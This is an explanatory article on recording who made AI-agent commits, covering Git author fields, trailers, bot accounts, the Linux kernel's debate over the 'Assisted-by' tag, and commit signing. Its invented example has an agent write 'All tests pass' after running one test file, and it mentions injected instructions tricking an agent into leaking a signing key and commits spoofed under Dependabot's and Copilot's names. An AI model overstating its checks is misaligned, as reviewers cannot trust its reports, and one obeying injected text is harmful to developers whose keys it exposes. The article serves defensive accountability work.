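# Signing and attributing commits and pull requests written by AI agents

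## What does Git record about who made a change?

Git is a version-control system, a program that saves versions of a project's files and lets many people work on them at once. Linus Torvalds wrote it in 2005 for the Linux kernel, and nearly all professional developers now use it. A saved change is called a commit, and a repository contains all of a project's commits and files. Most open-source projects keep a shared copy of their repository on a hosting platform, usually GitHub, where people propose changes and others review them.

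For most of Git's history, people wrote the changes, except for routine ones made by scripts. AI coding agents, which write and test code from a request in plain language, now make commits too. Someone who approves such a change, or later finds that it broke something, may want to know which program wrote it, who requested it, and what the program did while writing it. Git has no fields for this information. It has two fields for people, author and committer, and the machine that makes the commit fills in both.

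### Inside a commit

Take an invented case. Dana Reyes maintains a small software library, and its users complain that it rejects dates with the day first. She asks a coding agent to fix the bug. The agent edits the parser, runs some tests and makes a commit. In the format that Git uses for storage, the commit looks like this:

```
tree 9c4e1f0b7a2d5c83e6f19b04d7a8c25e3f60b1d2
parent 3b7d90e2c5f4a1680d9e7c3b52f8a6140ce9d7b5
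author Dana Reyes <dana@example.com> 1796119920 +0000
committer Dana Reyes <dana@example.com> 1796119920 +0000

Fix parsing of dates that put the day first

Dates such as 31/12/2026 raised an error because the parser
expected the month first. All tests pass.

Co-authored-by: Coding Agent <agent@example.com>
```

The tree line identifies the project's top-level directory. A tree lists filenames with an ID for the contents of each, and subdirectories are also trees, so this line determines the contents of every file in the project. The parent line points to the previous commit. (A project's first commit has no parent, and a commit that merges lines of work has two or more.) The author and committer lines come next, each with a name, an email address, a time in seconds since the start of 1970 and a time zone. The message follows after a blank line. Git works out the difference between the old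 and new files from the parent whenever someone asks to see it, rather than storing it.

The author is the person who wrote the change, and the committer is the person who recorded it in Git. They are usually the same person, but they differ in projects like the Linux kernel, where contributors send changes by email and a small number of maintainers commit them.

The commit's own ID is missing from the text above because Git computes it from that text:

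ID = H(type, tree, parents, author, committer, message)

H is a cryptographic hash function. It turns an input of any length into a short string, here 40 hexadecimal digits, and in practice two different inputs never produce the same string. If somebody changes one character of the date parser, the file gets a new ID, and so do the tree that lists the file, the commit, and every later commit, since each commit contains its parent's ID. Correcting a typo in the commit message or changing the author's name also changes the ID of that commit and every later one.

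A commit therefore never changes. The command `git commit --amend` makes a second commit with the same parent as the first and moves the branch to it. The first commit remains for a while, and Git may delete it once no branch, tag or local log leads to it.

A commit's ID is a hash that covers its files, author and committer names, and message, so anyone who recorded the ID can later check for tampering. But a valid ID doesn't show that this information was true to begin with. A commit with a false author has just as valid an ID as one with the correct author. Similarly, if an agent writes "All tests pass" in the message, Git stores that sentence exactly as written, without running any tests or storing any test output.

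### Names that anyone can type

Git reads the author and committer from environment variables such as `GIT_AUTHOR_NAME`, then from the settings `user.name` and `user.email`, and if those are missing, it uses the computer's user name and host name. It doesn't verify any of them. The option `--author="Ada Lovelace <ada@example.com>"` records Ada Lovelace as the author, and `--date` can backdate the commit. According to the manual, the name "has no effect on authentication". An agent that runs on Dana's laptop and calls `git commit` without further settings will record her as both author and committer, which is how her name got into both lines above.

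Authentication happens at the next step, when a person or program, called the pusher, uploads ("pushes") the commit to the shared repository. The hosting platform requires a credential and checks that the account behind it has permission to write. *Attributing Open-Source Contributions is Critical but Difficult* (Holtgrave, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) explains that the platform authenticates the pusher, but the pusher can set the author, committer and co-authors to any text. To demonstrate this, one of the researchers pushed a commit with the email address of Dependabot, GitHub's bot for updating a project's dependencies. GitHub displayed the fake commit exactly as it displays Dependabot's real ones.

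The fake worked because GitHub uses the email address in a commit to decide whose picture to show beside it. GitHub's *Troubleshooting commits* explains that the platform links a commit to whichever account has that address. The link is not part of the commit, so the hash does not protect it. Holtgrave and colleagues describe how a user could add an unclaimed address to an account without proving ownership of it. GitHub then credited that account with every old commit carrying the address, while the commits and their IDs stayed the same. Of the 25.9 million commits the researchers collected, about 3 million had no account attached.

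Comparing the pusher with the names in the commit is an obvious check but a weak one, because honest projects often fail it. Holtgrave and colleagues gathered 437,211 commits that 6,649 accounts pushed to 7,546 repositories between April and July 2024. Author, committer and pusher were the same account for only 30.1% of the commits, and 85.9% of the repositories had at least one push where they differed. Some mismatches come from ordinary review, where one person merges another's work. JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, pushes its IntelliJ code through a bot. Drupal's GitHub repository is a copy of one kept elsewhere, and a single account uploads everybody's commits. A mismatch shows that a commit with one person's name on it was pushed from another account, which is useful to know but far from evidence of forgery.

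A commit has no field for the pusher's name, which the platform keeps in a separate log. GitHub's *Using the activity view to see changes to a repository* describes a page that lists pushes and merges with the authenticated user behind each. Copying the repository to another machine copies the commits but not that log. The public event feed that the researchers had to rely on went back only 90 days and included at most 300 events per project.

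Git does offer one field that a stranger cannot simply type, an optional cryptographic signature made with a private key.

### Trailers and notes

Git has no field for recording that an AI wrote a change, so tools put this information in the commit message, usually in a trailer such as the `Co-authored-by` line in Dana's commit. A trailer is a line with a key made of letters, digits and hyphens, then a colon, then a value. Trailers sit together in a block at the very end of the message, after a blank line. Programs that search for trailers will miss a label in the middle of the message. They will also miss a bare web address on the last line, because Git doesn't treat the colon in "https:" as a separator. A link to an agent's session therefore needs its own key for Git's tools to find it.

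A trailer is part of the commit message, which the commit's hash covers, so removing the trailer produces a different commit. But a trailer is no better authenticated than the author line. Dana could have deleted the `Co-authored-by` line before committing, or added one for an agent she never used.

A Git note is text that someone attaches to an existing commit. Git stores it separately under `refs/notes/commits`, so adding a note doesn't change the commit's ID. This makes notes useful for information that arrives after the commit is made, such as a test result or the address of a session log. However, someone can also edit, overwrite or remove a note without changing the commit's ID. Git keeps a history of changes to the notes, so a careful reader may be able to see that this has happened.

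Notes can also be left behind when someone amends a commit or rebases it (replays it on top of a different parent). Each note belongs to one commit ID, and the rewritten commit has a new ID. Git can copy notes to the new commit, but only if the user has configured which notes to copy, and that setting is empty by default.

### How a change joins the main history

Developers rarely commit directly to a project's main branch, the line of history that everybody shares. They and AI agents push commits to a side branch and open a pull request, which is a proposal on the hosting platform to merge that branch, with a description and a place for comments. The platform stores the pull request outside Git, so its description and discussion, like the push log, are not copied with the commits.

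After a reviewer approves the proposal, someone merges it. GitHub's *Pull request merges* describes three merge methods, which treat the original commits very differently.

| Method | What reaches the main branch | What happens to Dana's commit |
|---|---|---|
| Merge commit | Every commit from the side branch, plus one that joins the two histories | It stays, with the same ID |
| Squash and merge | One new commit that combines all the others | A commit with a new ID and an editable message takes its place |
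| Rebase and merge | A fresh copy of each commit, in a straight line | A copy with a new ID and new committer details takes its place |

Only the first method keeps what the agent committed. In a squash, GitHub drafts the message for the main branch from the pull request's title, its description or the commits, depending on the project's settings. The person merging can then rewrite that message, so they decide whether to keep "All tests pass" and the lines below it. GitHub warns that squashing loses the record of who authored the individual commits and when. The names can survive, because GitHub lists everyone who authored a squashed commit as a co-author of the new one, but a reader can no longer tell who wrote which part.

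When GitHub rebases commits, it keeps them separate but gives each a new ID. It also drops any verified signatures, because the new commits are modified copies and GitHub does not have the committer's private key to sign them again.

This tidying is routine, and many teams prefer it because a side branch often holds a dozen small corrections that nobody wants to read again. But after a squash or a rebase, a log, note or database entry that uses the original ID of Dana's commit will refer to a commit that is not in the main history.

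### The agent and its session

*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a large language model that has access to tools and runs in a loop to reach a goal. The software around the model, called its harness, sends it the task and a list of the tools. The model's reply may contain a tool call, for instance to search the code, edit a file or run a command. The harness carries out the call, sometimes after asking the user for permission, then adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model's reply indicates that the task is complete. Committing the work and opening a pull request are also tool calls.

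Earlier AI assistants suggested the next few lines in an editor, and a person accepted each suggestion and made the commit. An agent may instead go through dozens of steps that nobody watches.

The traces an agent leaves depend on where it runs. A local agent runs on the developer's computer and uses the developer's files, Git settings and often credentials for pushing. The log of its work is usually stored on that computer too. A cloud agent runs on a server belonging to the platform or the agent's vendor, in a temporary environment with a copy of the repository. It pushes with the access the project has granted it, often through its own account, and the vendor keeps the log.

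One run, from the user's prompt to the agent's last message, is a session, and the stored log of it is the session record. Research papers call this a trajectory. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, write it as a sequence:

τ = ⟨u₀, (m₁, c₁, o₁), …, (mₖ, cₖ, oₖ), m_final⟩

Here u₀ is the user's request. Each of the k rounds has agent messages m, tool calls c and their outputs o, and m_final is the agent's closing message, which summarizes its work. For the date bug, the record might contain the following.

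| Part | What it holds in general | In Dana's session |
|---|---|---|
| User request | The task and its constraints | A request to accept dates such as 31/12/2026 |
| Agent messages | Plans, assumptions, claims of completion | "The parser expects the month first"; later, "All tests pass" |
| Tool calls | Searches, edits and commands, with their arguments | An edit to the parser; a command to run the tests in `test_dates.py` |
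| Tool outputs | Retrieved code, errors, test results | "14 passed" |

The last two rows change how the commit message reads. The agent ran only one test file, and all 14 tests in it passed. Dana's library has other test files, and one of them may well depend on the old behaviour. The commit doesn't show that the agent never ran them, but a reader can find this in the session record within a minute. Luo and colleagues point out more generally that messages contain the agent's intentions and claims, whereas tool outputs show what its actions led to, so a reader who compares them can spot a claim that goes further than the agent's checks.

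A session record is only a file or some rows in a vendor's database. Dana could delete the awkward parts of hers before showing it. She could also show the record of a different run that produced similar code, and nothing Git stores in the commit would reveal the substitution.

### Four questions for any scheme

Bot accounts, signatures, trailers and session links are all meant to make agents' changes traceable, but their functions differ and are easy to confuse. Four questions distinguish them.

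1. Which account made the change? For Dana's commit this means the account that pushed it, whatever the author line contains.
2. Has it been altered? The files, the names and the message should be the ones the agent committed, or else a reader should be able to see that a squash or a rebase has replaced them.
3. Which session produced it? An answer has to lead to one particular run, with its prompt and its tool outputs. "Dana's agent" or the name of a product is too broad, since the same agent may have run fifty times that week.
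4. Is the record of that session complete and true? The record should include the command that ran only `test_dates.py`, and the output should be what the test program really printed.

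## Whose name goes on an agent's commit?

Since Git accepts any text as a commit's author, whoever builds or runs a coding agent has to decide whose name to fill in. Three arrangements are in use: the agent is the author and the person is the co-author, the person is the author and the agent is the co-author, or the person is the only author and discloses the AI's help in a separate trailer. The samples below show Dana's date fix under each arrangement, without the tree, parent and committer lines.

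### The agent as author

According to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*, the company's Copilot cloud agent is the author of its commits, the person who started the task is the co-author, and each commit message includes a link to the session log.

```
author Copilot <copilot@example.com>

Fix parsing of dates that put the day first

(link to the session log)

Co-authored-by: Dana Reyes <dana@example.com>
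```

The command `git blame` shows the author of the latest change to each line of a file, so someone who runs it on the date parser two years from now will see Copilot's name beside the repaired line. Dana's name is in the commit message, where `Co-authored-by` credits her with writing the change, although she only typed a one-sentence request.

Copilot can be an author that GitHub recognizes because it has an account. GitHub offers two kinds of account for programs. A machine user is an ordinary account, with a password and an email address, that somebody registers for a program to use, and its name need not reveal this. Most agent vendors instead register a GitHub App, and GitHub then creates an account whose name ends in `[bot]`. Ordinary usernames can't contain square brackets, so nobody can register a personal account with that ending. Nobody logs in to the bot account with a password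 either. It works like this:

1. A repository's owner installs the app and chooses which repositories it can reach. The owner also approves the permissions it requests, such as writing code or opening pull requests.
2. When the agent has work to do, the vendor's server signs a short request with the app's private key and sends it to GitHub.
3. GitHub checks the signature and returns an access token, which expires after an hour and works only within the permissions that the owner approved.
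4. The agent uses the token to push commits and open a pull request, and GitHub logs the bot account as the one that did so.

| Agent | Bot account on GitHub |
|---|---|
| Copilot cloud agent | `copilot-swe-agent[bot]`, which GitHub displays as Copilot |
| Devin, from the company Cognition | `devin-ai-integration[bot]` |
| Jules, from Google | `google-labs-jules[bot]` |
| Cursor, a code editor with its own agent | `cursor[bot]` |

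A bot account identifies a product. Every Devin customer who installs the app gets the same `devin-ai-integration[bot]`, so the name on a pull request doesn't show who requested the code or which session produced it. The brackets in the name protect only the account, not a commit's author line, where Holtgrave and colleagues faked Dependabot. An app can also act on behalf of a person who has authorized it, and GitHub then logs the person's account.

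### The person as author, the agent as co-author

A local agent's commits name the developer as author unless the tool changes this. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both leave the author line alone and by default add themselves in a trailer. Microsoft's VS Code editor has a setting for a similar line. Dana's original commit followed this pattern, and with Claude Code it would look like this:

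```
author Dana Reyes <dana@example.com>

Fix parsing of dates that put the day first

Co-authored-by: Claude <noreply@anthropic.com>
```

Now `git blame` shows Dana's name, and a reader has to open the full message to learn about the agent. The co-author trailer credits Claude for writing all of the code, whereas in the first sample it credited Dana for a sentence of instructions. A program that counts co-authors can't tell these cases apart unless it can identify which names belong to agents.

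How the line gets into the message affects how far anyone can rely on it. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* describes the `commit_attribution` setting, which OpenAI added to Codex in February 2026. By default, Codex adds `Co-authored-by: Codex <noreply@openai.com>`. A user can replace this line with any text, or remove it by setting an empty string. The text doesn't update automatically, so a team that includes a model's name has to edit the setting whenever it switches models.

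OpenAI's developers first tried to add the line with a Git hook, a script that Git runs automatically, in this case while preparing the commit message. They then chose a simpler method, in which Codex adds an instruction to the model's prompt when it is about to commit, and the model writes the trailer with the rest of the message. The label therefore depends on the model following that instruction, which Vaughan considers reliable in practice but not guaranteed. If Dana lets Codex edit the parser and then types `git commit` herself, the commit gets no label, even though the agent wrote all of the code.

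For teams that need a guarantee, Vaughan suggests going back to a hook. But the hook in the example adds the Codex line to every commit, so it mislabels the ones Dana writes by hand. A team can also give all its members the same default by storing the setting in the repository. As of March 2026, though, the file that administrators use to enforce Codex policies did not cover this setting, so developers could still turn the label off.

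### The person as the only author

The Linux kernel's developers wanted AI's help on record without naming an AI as an author of any kind. Under the rules they adopted in early 2026 and later simplified, Dana's commit would look like this:

```
author Dana Reyes <dana@example.com>

Fix parsing of dates that put the day first

Assisted-by: LLM
Signed-off-by: Dana Reyes <dana@example.com>
```

An `Assisted-by` trailer has no email address, so GitHub can't match it to an account and doesn't show a profile picture or co-author.

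The `Signed-off-by` line is much older. In 2003 the software company SCO sued IBM over code that IBM had allegedly copied from Unix into Linux. The next year Torvalds introduced the sign-off so that every contribution would have a named person vouching for its origin. Someone who adds the line affirms the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short text that many other projects have adopted. Android's *Sign your work* and *Developer Certificate Of Origin* are two of the many copies online. The contributor certifies one of the first three statements below, and always the fourth:

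- (a) I created the contribution "in whole or in part" and have the right to submit it under the open-source licence indicated in the file.
- (b) It builds on earlier work, and that work's open-source licence gives me the right to submit it with my changes.
- (c) Someone who certified (a), (b) or (c) gave it directly to me, and I have not changed it.
- (d) I understand that the contribution is public, and that the project may keep and redistribute a record of it indefinitely, including my sign-off.

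A sign-off is plain text and involves no cryptography. Each kernel maintainer who forwards a change, called a patch, adds another sign-off, so the finished commit lists everyone who vouched for the change.

The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding a `Signed-off-by` line, because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, check its licensing, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility. The current documentation also forbids an assistant that finds a bug from sending anything itself, so a bot can't submit its own work.

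The certificate doesn't fit AI-written code perfectly. If Dana typed one sentence and the agent wrote the fix, it's debatable whether she created even part of it. She also has no practical way to check whether the model reproduced somebody else's code from its training data. The kernel's rule doesn't solve either problem, but it establishes who is responsible for them.

### How Linux adopted a disclosure tag and then dropped it

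The `Assisted-by` line had a short life. At the 2025 Maintainers Summit, an annual meeting of about 30 invited kernel developers, Sasha Levin pushed for a written policy on AI. As It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) recounts, the meeting agreed that a human must be accountable for every patch, that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome and that contributors should disclose their tools. Levin promised to write this down but made no commitment to enforce it. The *History log of /linux/Documentation/process/coding-assistants.rst* dates the text to 23 December 2025, and it shipped with Linux 7.0. Its first format was detailed:

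```
Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION [TOOL1] [TOOL2]
```

The optional items at the end were for specialized analysis programs. Bommarito (2026) used two agents for *checkpatch: recognize Assisted-by: tag*, a proposal to make the kernel's patch-checking script accept the new trailer, and listed them as `Claude:claude-opus-4-6` and `Codex:gpt-5-4`. Both labels are more specific than "Claude" or "Copilot", but thousands of other sessions used the same models.

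On 1 July 2026 Christian Brauner, who maintains core parts of the kernel's file-system code, asked why the project collected this information at all. In a message headed *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, Brauner (2026) complained that Git history had begun to work "like a free advertising platform for a bunch of AI companies", and saw no use for the model names except perhaps for popularity statistics. Brauner would have preferred no disclosure rule and wrote that most people outside the core group were ignoring it anyway, but proposed cutting the line to `Assisted-by: LLM` as a compromise.

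The next day another developer, Jeff Layton, posted a patch to remove the requirement. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, objected in the thread *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution* (Kroah-Hartman, 2026). He wrote that the tag was a signal to review a patch differently, and that neither the wording nor statistics mattered. He said contributors who left it out could be asked about it, and "that's on them" if they lied.

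Others doubted that the tag was informative enough to act on. Hildenbrand (2026) noted in the same thread that reviewers couldn't tell from a missing tag whether the contributor had used an LLM, or from a tag how the LLM had been used. Another reply asked how much help should count, since the rule treated a patch that a model wrote in one go much like one that a person had carefully reviewed. One developer wanted contributors to describe the model's role, with examples ranging from "translate commit message" to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". In reply, Brauner preferred to have no kernel-wide rule and let each part of the project set its own. By then, few people defended the model names. Theodore Ts'o noted, in a message quoted by Carvalho Chehab (2026), that some developers might be using unreleased products whose names weren't public.

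Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, posted Brauner's shorter version for approval on 22 July. In *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, Corbet (2026) was nervous about setting policy without a clear consensus, and mentioned that at least one maintainer was deleting the tags from patches before applying them. Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested a way to make the line more informative without advertising anybody's product. In a reply to Corbet, Ryabitsev (2026) gave this example:

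```
Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]
```

Here the words in brackets describe what the model did, and "codegen" is short for code generation. Ryabitsev had found it easy to get an agent to fill them in, but didn't ask for the format to be part of Corbet's patch. The format would have answered Hildenbrand's complaint, at least where the agent's description was accurate. The version that went into the kernel documentation was Brauner's plain `Assisted-by: LLM`, with room only for the names of analysis tools.

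Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) relays a compliance count by LWN, a news site for Linux developers. Of the 18,533 changes in the Linux 7.3 cycle up to its seventh test release, 1,884 had the tag, or about 10%. At the Maintainers Summit in Prague on 8 October, Dave Airlie, who maintains the graphics code, guessed that about 90% of contributors were using LLMs. The first figure is a share of changes and the second is a guess about people, but the gap is so large that a missing tag was clearly not evidence of human work.

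Some contributors had never read the rule, and others feared a backlash if they admitted to using AI. Torvalds worried that a mandatory tag would scare people away from the tools. Corbet argued that the project should either enforce the rule or drop it. Shuah Khan still found the tag useful, but the attendees agreed to drop the rule.

The next day, Levin, who had written the original policy, posted a patch to remove the tag. By then Kroah-Hartman had switched to supporting the removal, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). Laurent Pinchart, who had said in July that information about AI use affected how he reviewed and prioritized a patch, still wanted the project to set clear expectations. Torvalds replied sarcastically that perhaps developers should also give up compilers and write in assembly language to prove that they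 understood their programs. He said he cared whether people understood what they were submitting, whatever tools they had used.

Levin's patch was still awaiting a merge on 16 October. Since then, the kernel documentation has dropped its section on attribution but kept its ban on sign-offs by AI agents. Linux therefore settled on a human author, a human sign-off and no AI trailer.

Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) quotes LWN's report that the summit suggested putting this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a series of patches. A contributor has room there to explain what the model did. Torvalds did something similar that month for patches written with Claude Code. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) relays his statement that the assistant had written the implementation,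 the tests and the first documentation, and that he had run the benchmarks himself. Those details are far more useful to a reviewer than "LLM". But Git doesn't store the cover letter with the commits, so someone who investigates a bug years later would have to find it in the mailing list's archive.

LPAR, a blog, attacks the decision because, if defects increase, nobody will be able to check easily whether AI-written code is responsible. This loss is real but smaller than it sounds, because comparing tagged and untagged changes would have misclassified most of the AI-assisted work. LPAR also argues that unlabelled AI code will make the kernel's licence impossible to enforce in the United States, where AI output has no copyright and applicants for copyright registration have to separate it from their own work. This argument goes too far, because the guidance LPAR cites is for people registering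 a copyright, and human developers wrote most of the kernel long before these tools existed.

The kernel's current instructions also ask for disclosure about testing. An assistant that finds a bug should try to build a reproducer, a small test that triggers the bug, then write a fix and check that it works. If it couldn't build or test the fix, it has to say so explicitly. In Dana's case, the reviewer would have learned from an honest disclosure that the agent ran only one test file, which none of the trailers in this section would show.

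### Should an agent be a co-author?

The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts several hundred open-source projects, has an unofficial draft of guidance meant to accommodate both sides, *"Authored by" and "Co-authored" tags*. It would not bind individual projects even if the foundation approved it. The draft treats the human who made the substantive creative choices as the author, even if an AI tool drafted parts of the code. It bases this on *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a 2025 US appeals court ruling that only a human can be an author under copyright law. Projects may still list an AI under `co-authored-by` to record where the code came from, but not as a legal claim.

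The draft isn't entirely consistent about how to credit tools. It accepts `co-authored-by: Claude` as a convention, but its best practices reserve `co-authored-by` for people and suggest a new trailer, `ai-assisted-by`, for tools. Nobody could mistake the new trailer for a claim of authorship, but it is not yet a standard, and hosting platforms don't display it as they do a co-author.

That visibility is the main practical reason to name an agent as co-author. Vaughan notes that GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket all display the line, so a team gets a searchable record without installing anything. A team could require two human approvals for every change with a Codex label, or check the labelled commits first when something breaks. Brauner would reply that the same visibility gives AI companies free publicity in the permanent history of other people's projects. A neutral label such as `Assisted-by: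 LLM` addresses that objection and is still searchable, but it leaves out the picture and the product's name.

A second reason is accuracy, since a commit with only Dana's name gives a false impression if an agent wrote the whole change. Torvalds's comparison with compilers is a counterargument, because nobody lists a compiler as a co-author, but two differences weaken it. A compiler follows fixed rules to translate source code that the reviewer can read. An agent starts from a prompt that the reviewer usually hasn't seen and makes design decisions, including which tests to run.

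The argument for naming only a person is about accountability. If the date fix breaks something, the maintainers need someone who can explain it, repair it and answer for its licence. Claude can't fill that role, and a co-author line might let Dana treat the bug as partly Claude's fault. This criticism applies most to the first arrangement, where Copilot is the author and Dana, the only person named in the commit, has promised nothing by starting a task. A project can require her to sign off before anyone merges the change.

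Such a sign-off settles who is responsible, and a separate trailer can still record what tool she used. Linux combined the two for months. Its developers gave up the trailer because it relied on contributors to volunteer the information and most of the changes arrived without it, not because of accountability. Claude Code and Codex add their labels by default, so a developer has to deliberately leave them out.

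## What does a signature on an agent's commit prove?

Author lines, trailers and sign-offs are plain text that anyone can type. Git also supports cryptographic signatures, which require a secret key. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the key signed that exact commit. For an agent's commit, the signer could be the agent's vendor, the developer who started the agent, or anyone who can run commands on the machine where the agent worked.

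### How Git signs a commit

Signing uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and gives out the public key. A program computes a signature from a text and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the text. The check fails if even one character of the text has changed.

Git's manual describes what happens when Dana runs `git commit -S`:

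1. Git writes out the commit as usual.
2. It passes this text to a separate signing program, which returns a signature.
3. It inserts the signature into the commit as an extra header called `gpgsig`, after the committer line.

Git then computes the commit's ID from the whole text, including the signature. If P is the commit without its signature, sk the private key and pk the public key, then:

σ = Sign(sk, P)

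ID = H(P with σ inserted)

Verify(pk, P, σ) = valid or invalid

Here is Dana's commit with a signature and a session link. The link is in the `Agent-Logs-Url` trailer, which GitHub uses for Copilot (GitHub, *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*, 2026).

```
tree 9c4e1f0b7a2d5c83e6f19b04d7a8c25e3f60b1d2
parent 3b7d90e2c5f4a1680d9e7c3b52f8a6140ce9d7b5
author Dana Reyes <dana@example.com> 1796119920 +0000
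committer Dana Reyes <dana@example.com> 1796119920 +0000
gpgsig -----BEGIN SSH SIGNATURE-----
 (several lines of letters and digits)
 -----END SSH SIGNATURE-----

Fix parsing of dates that put the day first

Dates such as 31/12/2026 raised an error because the parser
expected the month first. All tests pass.

Agent-Logs-Url: (address of the session log)
Co-authored-by: Coding Agent <agent@example.com>
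```

`git verify-commit` separates the signature from the rest of the commit's text and checks it against that text. The text's tree line contains an ID derived from the project's files, so the signature covers them too. Adding, removing or replacing a signature changes the commit's ID but not its code.

### Where the keys come from

A signature mathematically links a commit to a key, but something else has to link the key to a name. Signing methods differ mainly in what provides that second link.

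| Method | Where the key comes from | What links it to a name | Can GitHub verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPG | The signer generates it, and can set an expiry date or revoke it | The account where the signer registers the key | Yes |
| SSH | The signer generates it, or reuses the key they log in with | The account where the signer registers the key | Yes |
| S/MIME | The signer's organization issues it with a certificate | A certificate authority that web browsers also trust | Yes |
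| Gitsign | The program makes a new key that lasts about ten minutes | A certificate that names the signer's login | No |

Gitsign is part of Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software without long-lived keys. According to Sigstore's *Gitsign*, a developer who commits with the tool logs in through GitHub, Google or Microsoft. Sigstore then issues a short-lived certificate for that identity, and Gitsign signs the commit and records the signature in a public log called Rekor. The log entry later shows that the certificate was valid when the developer used it.

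GitHub marks commits signed with Sigstore's `gitsign` as unverified, because it doesn't trust Sigstore's certificates and treats them as invalid once they expire. Git's own `verify-commit` confirms that the signature is valid and in Sigstore's log, but doesn't check whose it is, so a stranger's signature also passes. Sigstore recommends `gitsign verify` instead, which requires the user to specify the expected identity.

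An automated job can also sign commits. Lynch's *Keyless Git commit signing with Gitsign and GitHub Actions* describes how to set this up. The certificate then names the workflow, and there is no permanent key for an attacker to steal. An agent running in such a job could sign its commits the same way, though GitHub wouldn't give them a "Verified" badge.

### How GitHub decides to show the badge

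GitHub's *REST API endpoints for Git commits* lists the reasons why a signature can fail. For a GPG signature to earn the Verified badge, all of these have to be true:

- The signature matches the commit.
- Someone has registered the key with a GitHub account.
- The key has not expired, and its owner marked it as usable for signing.
- The committer's email address belongs to a GitHub account whose owner has confirmed it.
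- The key lists that address among its identities.

GitLab's test for SSH keys is similar. According to *Sign commits and tags with SSH keys*, GitLab requires a registered key and a committer address that the account's owner has confirmed.

GitHub's Verified badge does not normally confirm who wrote a commit. Sharma and Kancherla (2025) explain in *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* that someone can name another person as author, sign the commit as its committer, and normally still get the badge. If the named author has turned on vigilant mode, an optional setting for people who sign all their work, GitHub downgrades the badge to "Partially verified" because the author may not have agreed to the commit. Vigilant mode also adds an "Unverified" label to unsigned commits in that person's name. By default, unsigned commits have no label, so a reader has to notice that the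 badge is missing.

GitHub's *About commit signature verification* explains that the platform checks a signature when someone pushes the commit, then stores the result permanently. The "Verified" badge stays even if the key later expires or its owner revokes it, which keeps a project's history stable when people leave or change keys. But if a thief signs commits with Dana's key for a week before she notices and revokes it, those commits keep their badges too. The stored date of each check can help her find them even if the thief faked the dates in the commits.

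Little can be inferred from a missing badge, because most developers don't sign their commits. Sharma and Kancherla examined 60 popular repositories over five years, excluding commits made by bots or on GitHub's website. About 10% of the remaining commits had a verified signature, and the share ranged from 2.55% in machine-learning projects to 28.35% in security projects.

The share looks higher when GitHub's own signatures are counted. GitHub automatically signs commits that people make on its website, including merges. Mockus (2026), in *Claimed or Attested?*, scanned 5.87 billion commits in World of Code, an archive of public repositories, and found signatures on 17.59%. GitHub had used one key to sign commits for 30.4 million different author names. About half of all authors had signatures only from a platform, and 0.74% had used a personal key. Most developers with a Verified badge in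 their history therefore have it because GitHub checked their login and signed for them.

### Who holds the key when an agent commits?

An agent's vendor can keep the signing key and sign commits on the agent's behalf. According to Cursor's *Secrets & Network*, the company's cloud agents sign every commit with a key in a hardware security module, a device that makes signatures without revealing the key. Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web* states that, for sessions on Anthropic's own servers, signing keys stay outside the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent works. If the agent could read the key, a malicious instruction hidden in a web page or code comment could trick it into uploading the key.

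A valid signature from Cursor shows that the commit came through Cursor's systems and that nobody has altered it since. The signature doesn't identify the customer or the session. It also may not show that a model wrote the code, because Cursor's users can open a terminal in the agent's environment. If the service signs everything committed there, a change that a person typed would get the same signature.

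GitHub can also sign commits for a vendor's bot account, but only if the app logs in as the bot and doesn't supply its own author or committer details. The author's name then comes from the account GitHub authenticated, which closes the gap in the badge test. The signature still doesn't identify the customer, only the product.

A local agent usually signs with the developer's key. Docker's *Use Git with sandboxes* explains how to let an agent in a sandbox sign with a key on the developer's own computer. A program on that computer, called an SSH agent, receives the text to be signed and returns a signature, so the private key never enters the sandbox. The coding agent can't copy the key, but it can request signatures while the connection is open. A commit can therefore carry the developer's valid signature even if the developer has never seen it.

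A key manager can make this harder. In 1Password's *git commit signing*, the program asks for a fingerprint or similar confirmation before letting the key sign. Dana would then have to be at her computer, though she could approve the request without reading the change. Someone checking the signature later can't tell whether she had this protection, because the signature looks the same either way. A personal key may also have more than one user. Mockus looked at 32,192 keys that had each signed for two apparently unrelated identities, and judged from names and email addresses that 72% of the keys were shared by two people.

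The weakest arrangement is to put a private key in the agent's own environment. Anyone who can run commands there, including the agent, can sign with the key or copy it to use elsewhere. A valid signature then shows only that the signer had access to that environment at some point.

It may not even satisfy a platform's rules. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Codex Web creates empty branches in repositories with required signed commits*, a user describes setting up a key this way for the company's cloud agent. The agent signed its commits locally, but when the repository required signatures, the branch that appeared on GitHub was empty. The user suspected the signing requirement but didn't know the cause. The service may make its own copy of a commit before publishing it, which would discard the original signature.

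### How Copilot went from unsigned to signed commits

GitHub's own agent, Copilot, made unsigned commits throughout 2025. safnet's *GitHub Copilot and Signed Commits* describes an attempt to imitate one in June of that year. After using Copilot on a repository, the blogger copied the agent's name and email address from the Git history and set them as the author of a new commit, which GitHub displayed as Copilot's. The blogger pointed to the missing Verified badge as a sign that the commit was fake, but Copilot's real commits had no badge either. A reader would have needed GitHub's separate record of who pushed the commits to tell them apart.

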